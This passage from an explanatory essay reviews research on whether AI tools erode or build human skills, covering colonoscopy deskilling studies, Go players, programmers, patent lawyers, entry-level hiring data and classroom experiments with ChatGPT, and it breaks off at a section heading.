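The evidence that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way is limited, though Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, treats it as settled. In a 2020 study, the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and found that those who had relied more on GPS had worse spatial memory. Thirteen of the drivers came back three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined the most. The follow-up measured change in the same people, but the sample was very small, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS or go without.

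### The Polish colonoscopies

The most discussed study of skill decay from AI concerns colonoscopies, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Skill at finding adenomas may be especially prone to decay because a doctor who misses one usually never finds out, so she has no warning that she is searching less well.

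*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. For a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

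Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The uncertainty in this six-point fall can be worked out from the counts alone:

- The standard error of the difference is √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648), which is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.
- A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

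The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be anywhere from small to very large. This crude calculation also treats the examinations as independent, although the same 19 endoscopists did all of them. When Budzyń and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists and for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived.

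Other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have found less. The patients changed too. More were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients have far fewer. The study adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of the difference between the groups probably remained after adjustment. She also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent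 inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The fall was also uneven. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, while the two that started lowest dropped much less. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. People who do unusually well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, even if their skill hasn't changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop at the best centres.

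The examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also less than the 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had got worse and the software only partly made up for it. But the rate would also have fallen if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is little time to forget something practised for decades, and Osmani wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around less when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may still recognise every adenoma she looks at. The distinction doesn't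 help a patient examined on a day without AI, but a doctor can probably change a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI software, and the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of whether each doctor was finding more or fewer adenomas than expected. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over the three years, and the others stayed about the same.

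*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, *Endoscopy*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years. Because the study had no group that never used AI, it cannot show whether those who improved learned from the software or would have improved even more without it.

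In February 2026, *Endoscopy* published an exchange of letters about these results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small: 31 cancers without AI against 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas against 72. The two groups of patients were the same size, so the difference in adenomas is negligible. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged two centimetres across, and the researchers argued that growths this large are hard to miss even without AI. They thought it more likely that the patients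 examined without AI happened to have more cancer. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to a proper test of whether skills decay. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, and then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. (Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.) The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. Between the first period and the last, the rate rose for three of them and fell for the other three.

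The same crude calculation used for the Polish figures puts the change for the experienced doctors between a fall of 4.9 points and a rise of 2.7. The trial therefore makes a lasting six-point loss unlikely, at least for these doctors and this measure, but a smaller loss remains possible. The software also did not help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

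Pedersen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If AI changes how carefully doctors search, the effect might wear off once they stop using it. This explanation fits a changed habit better than a lost skill, and it would also mean that the problem is worst where AI is available only some of the time.

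### Experts who use generative AI

The colonoscopy studies all involve polyp-detection software, which is not generative AI, and neither are autopilots or satellite navigation. But the same mechanism may apply, since a writer who waits for a chatbot's draft stops practising the first step of her work, much as an endoscopist who waits for a marker stops searching. Generative AI can also take over much more of a job. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and removes the polyps, while a programmer can hand over a whole program. However, the programmer can ask the AI to explain what it did, while the polyp software only draws a box without an explanation.

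Direct evidence about experts who use generative AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. Lenharo's overview from June 2026 includes no before-and-after test of experienced programmers, radiologists or writers. The programming experiment it describes measured what people learned from a new task, not whether they lost existing skills. It also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey did not measure whether they had lost any. The studies by Surati and Varanasi likewise relied on recruiters' and writers' descriptions of their own skills and did not test them.

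The closest case from office work involves older software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants whose employer took away an automated system they had used for more than ten years. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had used the system for longer than the period in any of the colonoscopy studies, and their loss of skill looks much more like real forgetting.

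### Go players

Experts can also improve by using AI. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Strong Go programs soon became available to everyone, and professionals began to study with them.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades. It rose clearly after AlphaGo, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. Professionals can't consult a program during an official game, so the improvement was in their unaided play.

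Some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Players can learn the openings a program plays most often by heart without understanding them, although choosing what to memorise is part of skill at Go. The group of players being compared also changes over the years, and younger professionals grew up with the programs.

Go players differ from endoscopists mainly in when they see the machine's answer. A Go player chooses a move, plays on, and afterwards learns from the program what would have been better. She gets as much practice as before, plus feedback that no human teacher could give. An endoscopist sees the program's marker while she is still searching for polyps. An editor could follow the Go players' example by correcting a text herself before asking a chatbot what she missed, but this saves her no time, and employers usually buy AI to save time.

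### When a lost skill matters

If the AI is always available and does the job better, losing the skill may do very little harm. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade argued this at a conference in New York. He used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they don't need to, because better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Some patients may still need open surgery, however, and a surgeon who can do it.

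How often AI must be available to do more good than harm depends on how much it helps and how much skill people lose. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If it also lowers detection by 6 points whenever it is off, as the Polish figures suggest, patients as a group gain as long as doctors have it in more than 43% of examinations, because 8 × 0.43 is about equal to 6 × 0.57. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in such trials were already searching less well without AI because they used it on other days. If those doctors had lost 6 points, AI's advantage over a doctor who has never used it would be only 2 points, and it would have to be on in more than 75% of examinations for patients to gain. Neither input is certain, but on this reasoning skill decay is a bigger risk for a hospital whose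 software often fails, or which can afford it in only some of its rooms, than for one that uses it for every patient.

Availability is not enough if the expert also has to catch the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that managers had installed because it made better decisions than people. A less skilled checker can still be useful if she makes different mistakes from the machine, but she has to be good enough to recognise when it is wrong. Recognising its mistakes is getting harder. Tanner reports a study in which o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched or beat doctors at diagnosing difficult cases, and models have improved a great deal since.

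Doctors may also shift some of their skill to other parts of the examination. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that an endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame can spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging which growths matter. This shift would be sensible, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows, but nobody has shown that the Polish doctors made it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

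Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the software off. Bainbridge proposed a similar hands-on period in every shift forty years earlier, but she did not have to consider patients when writing about a chemical plant. If AI does help doctors find adenomas, patients who come in on a practice day get a worse examination so that their doctors stay skilled for later patients. Simulators avoid this problem, as they do for pilots, but hospitals would have to pay for them and give doctors time away from patients.

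## Whether newcomers still learn their trade

AI could prevent newcomers from gaining the skills that experts already have. Trainees may let AI do the tasks that would have taught them, or employers may stop hiring trainees because AI does the work trainees used to do.

Beginners in many trades learn by doing work that is simple enough to hand over and useful enough to pay for. A junior lawyer, for example, searches old cases and writes first drafts, which a senior lawyer corrects. Cline (2026) argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that lawyers become competent through years of effortful, supervised practice, and that AI drafting and research disrupt this practice. Surgical trainees faced a similar problem before generative AI. Yao (2026) describes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* Matthew Beane's 2019 finding that surgical robots let the expert at the console control the whole operation.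 Trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to practise.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 developers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. All the developers then took a 14-question test, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

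The AI group averaged about 50% on the test and the others about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. This is 0.74 standard deviations, a measure based on the spread of scores that allows comparison across studies. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from about one to seven points. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time.

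The developers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught them the library. Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six ways the developers used the assistant.

| What the developers did | Number | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
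| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers who used AI to understand the code scored 69% on average and took about 23 minutes, slightly better and faster than the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged 33% and took about 24 minutes, so most of them learned less without saving much time. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with. The groups, of two to seven people each, are too small to settle this.

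The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted in InfoQ's (2026) round-up of replies, objected that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That is fair, but nearly everything is new to newcomers. A bigger problem for the critics' argument is that these developers were not new to programming. Anthropic, which ran the study, calls them "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were also tested minutes after the tasks, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later. GPT-4o was much weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, which can take on whole projects and leave beginners even less to practise on.

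### Patent lawyers and support agents

Working lawyers did better after a longer period with AI. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, David Autor and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group of patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. According to the trial's registration (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*), the test tasks were to write parts of a patent application from an inventor's notes and to correct two sample drafts. The raters did not know who had used AI.

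The trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, according to *Human Advancement* (2026) in the newsletter The Signal. When lawyers used AI, their work improved by 0.34 standard deviations (SD) after ten days and 0.38 SD after ninety, and juniors gained most. On a later task without AI, lawyers who had been using the assistant still beat the control group by 0.32 SD. Seniors gained 0.45 SD on that task. Juniors showed no average gain, but Yao notes that more of them did well and more did badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

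The trial found no average harm to juniors. They may have gained a little: lawyers overall gained 0.32 SD and seniors gained 0.45 SD, so the juniors' average gain would be zero only if about 70% of the lawyers were seniors. The AI group also received training in how to use AI for patent drafting, which may have taught them something about drafting itself. Google helped run the trial, and the plan put twice as many lawyers in the AI group as in the control group, partly to win users for a Google product.

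Novices seem to have learned from AI in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The AI software suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who used it resolved 15% more issues on average, and the new and less skilled ones gained most. Yao reports that when the software went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

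The three studies' results may differ because some learners still did more of the work themselves than others. Many times a day, a support agent had to read a suggestion, decide whether to send it and see how the customer reacted, so she was practising with good examples. A developer who pasted in a finished program also had a good example, but no reason to read it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a similar split among students, whose gains lasted if they used AI as a tutor and faded if it wrote for them.

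Prior knowledge may explain the difference between senior and junior lawyers. A senior who reads an AI draft can see why one claim is stronger than another, while a junior may not know which parts to imitate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because new support agents gained more than experienced ones, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the AI group scored lower at every level of coding experience. The kind of task probably matters too. Support questions are short and repetitive, so a novice can learn by copying good answers. A patent describes something new, so earlier drafts are less useful to copy.

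The studies also measured different things. An agent who had memorized good phrases would be faster during an outage but might still fail a quiz on why the phrases work. Shen and Tamkin quizzed their developers on that kind of understanding after half an hour with the tool, whereas the agents had used theirs for months.

### Practising for contests without AI

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for the traces AI would probably leave in practice sessions: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error. Yao then linked some users to the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both hold supervised finals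 where contestants cannot use AI.

Among users on neither roster, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. A difference of one standard deviation in how AI-like their practice looked was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain after ChatGPT's release. There was no clear link among users on the rosters. Among ICPC contestants who started after mid-2021, when AI coding tools were already available, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI-like patterns were on teams that scored higher in the finals.

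Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to help them practise, while others use it instead of practising. Both groups look alike on Codeforces, but the qualifying rounds for the elite contests keep out those who haven't learned. Alternatively, knowing that they will face a test without AI may lead people to practise properly. The data fit both explanations. If a test only sorts people, it helps an employer choose whom to hire, but if it changes how they practise, it also helps them learn.

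All of this evidence is indirect, because programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The change in practice did not coincide closely with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the ICPC result on its own narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so a user's rating may partly reflect AI help during the contest. The study makes it plausible that the split among junior lawyers also appears over years of practice, but it doesn't establish this.

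### Fewer openings for beginners

Newcomers who would use AI well still need someone to hire them. The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The study followed a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations in five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could help with or take over their tasks.

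Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Software development and customer service were among the hardest-hit occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates the figures monthly and reported in October 2026 that the declines among young workers were still deepening.

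Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left these jobs less often than before 2022, but too few were hired to replace them. Base pay barely changed. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, with no such pattern where they mostly work through tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and complements knowledge gained from experience. In the "Expertise" model, a job that loses its beginner tasks pays experts better and takes in fewer newcomers.

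Some support comes from a British study, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), in which companies that used AI hired fewer juniors and cut entry-level pay.

### Interest rates, education and timing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the same year ChatGPT was released, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. These changes would have hurt many young workers in occupations exposed to AI even without ChatGPT.

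Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. The difference was 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference to 15.2 points. The pattern also persisted when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs.

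Education is harder to rule out. When the researchers allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9.1 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be particularly good at what graduates learned in college, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They also found a similar difference in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests the problem isn't limited to graduates.

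The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release, before many employers could have reorganised their work around it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the analysis with the most controls found a significant decline only from 2024, so the earlier fall probably had other causes. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also been growing at different rates before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

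A general slowdown in hiring hurts newcomers most, because people who already have jobs can stay in them. Citing the job site Indeed, The Signal reports that American employers' hires in July 2026 equalled only 3.2% of employment and that 1.9% of workers quit. Few jobs open up when so few people leave. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be partly responsible.

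The ADP sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Brynjolfsson told Fortune in June 2026, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The shortage of openings for young people in exposed jobs is well documented. AI probably accounts for a larger share of it now than in 2024, but nobody can yet say how large.

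### The stock-formation gap

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes between the stock of people who already have a skill and the formation of that skill in people who don't. AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers. They show which tasks people bring and what the AI produces, but not whether anyone could do the task alone next time. Experiments can show this, but usually with no more than about a thousand participants over a short period. Fan calls the difference the stock-formation gap. Fan argues that current measurements could not detect a population-wide reduction in learning caused by AI, but does not claim that one has occurred. Fan proposes linking people's AI use, with their consent, to later tests without AI.

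A simple count shows why ordinary employment figures can also miss the problem. Suppose that a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom works for 20 years after qualifying, so that 50 retire every year. It hires 100 newcomers a year, and half of them become experts after five years. AI then causes employers to hire a fifth fewer newcomers, and a fifth fewer of those hired learn the trade. From the sixth year on, 32 people a year become experts instead of 50. (All the figures are invented.)

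| | Newcomers hired that year | New experts | Retirements | Experts at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Year 5 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Year 10 | 80 | 32 | 50 | 910 |
| Year 15 | 80 | 32 | 50 | 820 |
| Year 20 | 80 | 32 | 50 | 730 |

The number of experts stays the same for five years, then starts to fall. Because fewer beginners have joined, by year 15 the average expert has been qualified for about 11 years, up from 10, so average pay and performance may rise even as the number of experts falls.

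If either hiring or learning fell by a fifth and the other stayed the same, 850 experts would remain after 20 years. Payroll records would show a fall in hiring immediately, but might never show a fall in learning. An employer who kept promoting 50 people a year would still have 1,000 employees with the title of expert, and would find out which of them had not learned the trade only when they had to work without AI.

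Individual employers have little reason to correct this. A firm that trains a junior pays for her mistakes and her supervisor's time, and a competitor can hire her once she is good. Firms accepted this partly because juniors did useful routine work while they learned. If AI does that work more cheaply, training becomes only an expense, and each firm would prefer that others pay for it. Fan points to economic models in which automating entry-level tasks cuts off the supply of experienced workers in this way.

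However, the profession may not need 1,000 experts in 20 years. If AI can do a quarter of their work by then, 730 experts may be almost enough, and training more would waste young people's time. This is a serious possibility given how fast models have improved. Shortages also shrink to some extent as higher pay for experts attracts newcomers, who may learn faster if they use AI well.

But the correction is slow. If employers in the example noticed the problem at the end of year 10 and immediately restored the old hiring and training, the first of the extra newcomers would qualify in year 16. By then only 820 experts would be left, and going back to 100 hires a year would stop the decline but not reverse it. To return to 1,000 experts soon, the profession would have to train more people than ever before, with fewer experts to teach them.

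## Whether students learn and think less with AI

Chatbots can now write the essays and solve the problems that teachers set to make students think. Critics fear that students who hand over this work learn less, and that after years of doing so they will think less well. People had the same fear about earlier tools.

### Writing, calculators and the web

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus his invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will have the opposite effect. He says people will stop exercising their memory because they can rely on written marks, and pupils who read a lot without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer a reader's questions, because it only repeats the same words.

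Thamus may have been right that people who could write practised their memories less. But writing also let them follow arguments too long to keep in mind, and we know of his objection only because Plato wrote it down. His worry about pupils who only seem wise applies even better to AI, since a student can now hand in an essay she has not read. Socrates' complaint that written words cannot answer questions applies less well to chatbots, which do answer them.

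Pocket calculators caused a similar argument in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved them. But in fourth grade, sustained calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back, which makes sense because nine-year-olds are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and again found no loss of skill when pupils took tests without calculators. Calculator users still have to work out which sum to do, though, while a chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and write up the answer.

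The writer Nicholas Carr argued in a 2008 essay, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", and a book, *The Shallows* (2010), that constant skimming and clicking on the web was training people out of sustained reading. He said that he now struggled with long books himself. Carr's critics and supporters often cite a 2011 study of memory by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. People typed trivia into a computer, and those who thought the computer would save it remembered less of it than those who thought it would be erased. The finding became known as the "Google effect".

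Later tests of the effect had mixed results. In 2018 a large replication project failed to reproduce one of the study's experiments, which had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. The finding about saved information has held up better. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved material less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to save it. Storm and Stone had found in 2015 that saving one file helped people remember the next one they studied. People seem to stop memorising what they expect to look up, which leaves them more attention for other things. This is very different from having a damaged memory, though none of these experiments tested Carr's broader claim about concentration.

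### Why effort helps people learn

Cognitive offloading, or using a tool for a mental task, is usually sensible. Someone who writes a shopping list, for example, forgets fewer groceries. Offloading has a downside only if doing the task without the tool would have taught the person something they need later.

Doing the work oneself often teaches something, even when it feels inefficient. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more, 81% against 75%. A week later, they recalled 42%, while those who had practised remembering recalled 56%. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call this kind of effort a "desirable difficulty". Recalling a fact makes it easier to recall again, and trying to recall it shows students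 what they don't know. Rereading makes the text feel familiar, which students can easily mistake for knowing it. A clear explanation from a chatbot may have the same effect.

Only some difficulties are desirable. A student learns little from an hour spent looking for a book or staring at a paragraph that nobody has explained. Chatbots can remove both useful and useless effort, so the theory doesn't settle whether they help or harm learning.

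### Two experiments that found harm

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI and learning, which involved nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, while others also had one of two tools that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

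| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect. Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than the group without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. That exam drop of 5.4 points is about 0.19 standard deviations, and the true drop could be anywhere from about one to ten points. GPT Tutor removed nearly all the harm, but its students learned no more than those with books, even though they did more than twice as well in practice.

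The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. But the chatbot's mistakes don't seem to have caused most of the harm. On problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, students' practice scores were much lower, but their scores on the matching exam problems were not clearly lower. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". If so, current models, which would solve nearly all of these problems, would raise practice scores without preventing the harm. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

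In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui, who teaches business students in Rio de Janeiro, randomly assigned 120 of them either to a group that could use ChatGPT or to one that was to use only books, notes, databases and ordinary web searches. They had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test of what they remembered, with 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

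The students with ChatGPT had also spent less time on the work, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5. Spending less time therefore seems to explain some of the gap but not all of it, although the estimate is rough because the students reported their own hours.

The trial's result is less certain than it looks. Nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT stayed away from it, and more than a quarter of the students missed the test. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so students may have seen much of the material mainly in their classmates' presentations. Barcaui's claim that the ChatGPT group forgot faster is also uncertain, because he didn't test anyone at the start and assumed in his forgetting curves that both groups began at 100%. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less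 to begin with.

### An experiment that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students. In spring 2025 they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont into computer labs. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. In half of the labs, students could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. About two-thirds of these students used it.

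All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they came back and, again without help, answered ten questions and wrote another essay. They had not been told that there would be more tests.

| | Without AI access | Effect of AI access | In SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points | +0.28 |
| Test, one week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | +0.21 |
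| Essay, same day (AI allowed) | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 |
| Essay, one week later (no AI) | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 |

These are the average effects of being allowed to use AI, including on the third of the group who never opened ChatGPT. The effect on those who used it would be about 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

The 3.9-point gain a week later is less certain than the first gain, because a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. On the first test, more students in the AI group looked things up when they weren't supposed to. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody was caught cheating on the second test or admitted to it. The two tests have different weaknesses, but both show a gain for the AI group.

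Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Students with AI access spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task slightly more. Their first essays contained far more text that detection software flagged as AI-generated, but the difference disappeared in the second essays, which they had to write themselves.

Contractor and Reyes also had an assistant read the ChatGPT logs. Of the students who used it, 46 had it explain things or comment on their work, 7 had it write for them, and 20 did both. The first essays of the 7 who only had it write for them scored 1.50 SD above those of students without AI. A week later, their essays scored 0.14 SD below those of the students without AI, and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower. The students who had used AI only for explanations or comments were still 0.24 SD ahead of the students without AI on the test,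 and those who had done both were 0.28 SD ahead.

Seven students are too few to show that delegating lowers test scores, and they chose to delegate, so they may already have cared less about the topic. The classification is also uncertain, because when the researchers had an AI model sort the same logs, it put 18 students in the delegating group. The drop in essay quality is more convincing than the test scores because it was very large and has an obvious explanation.

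### Tutoring against delegation

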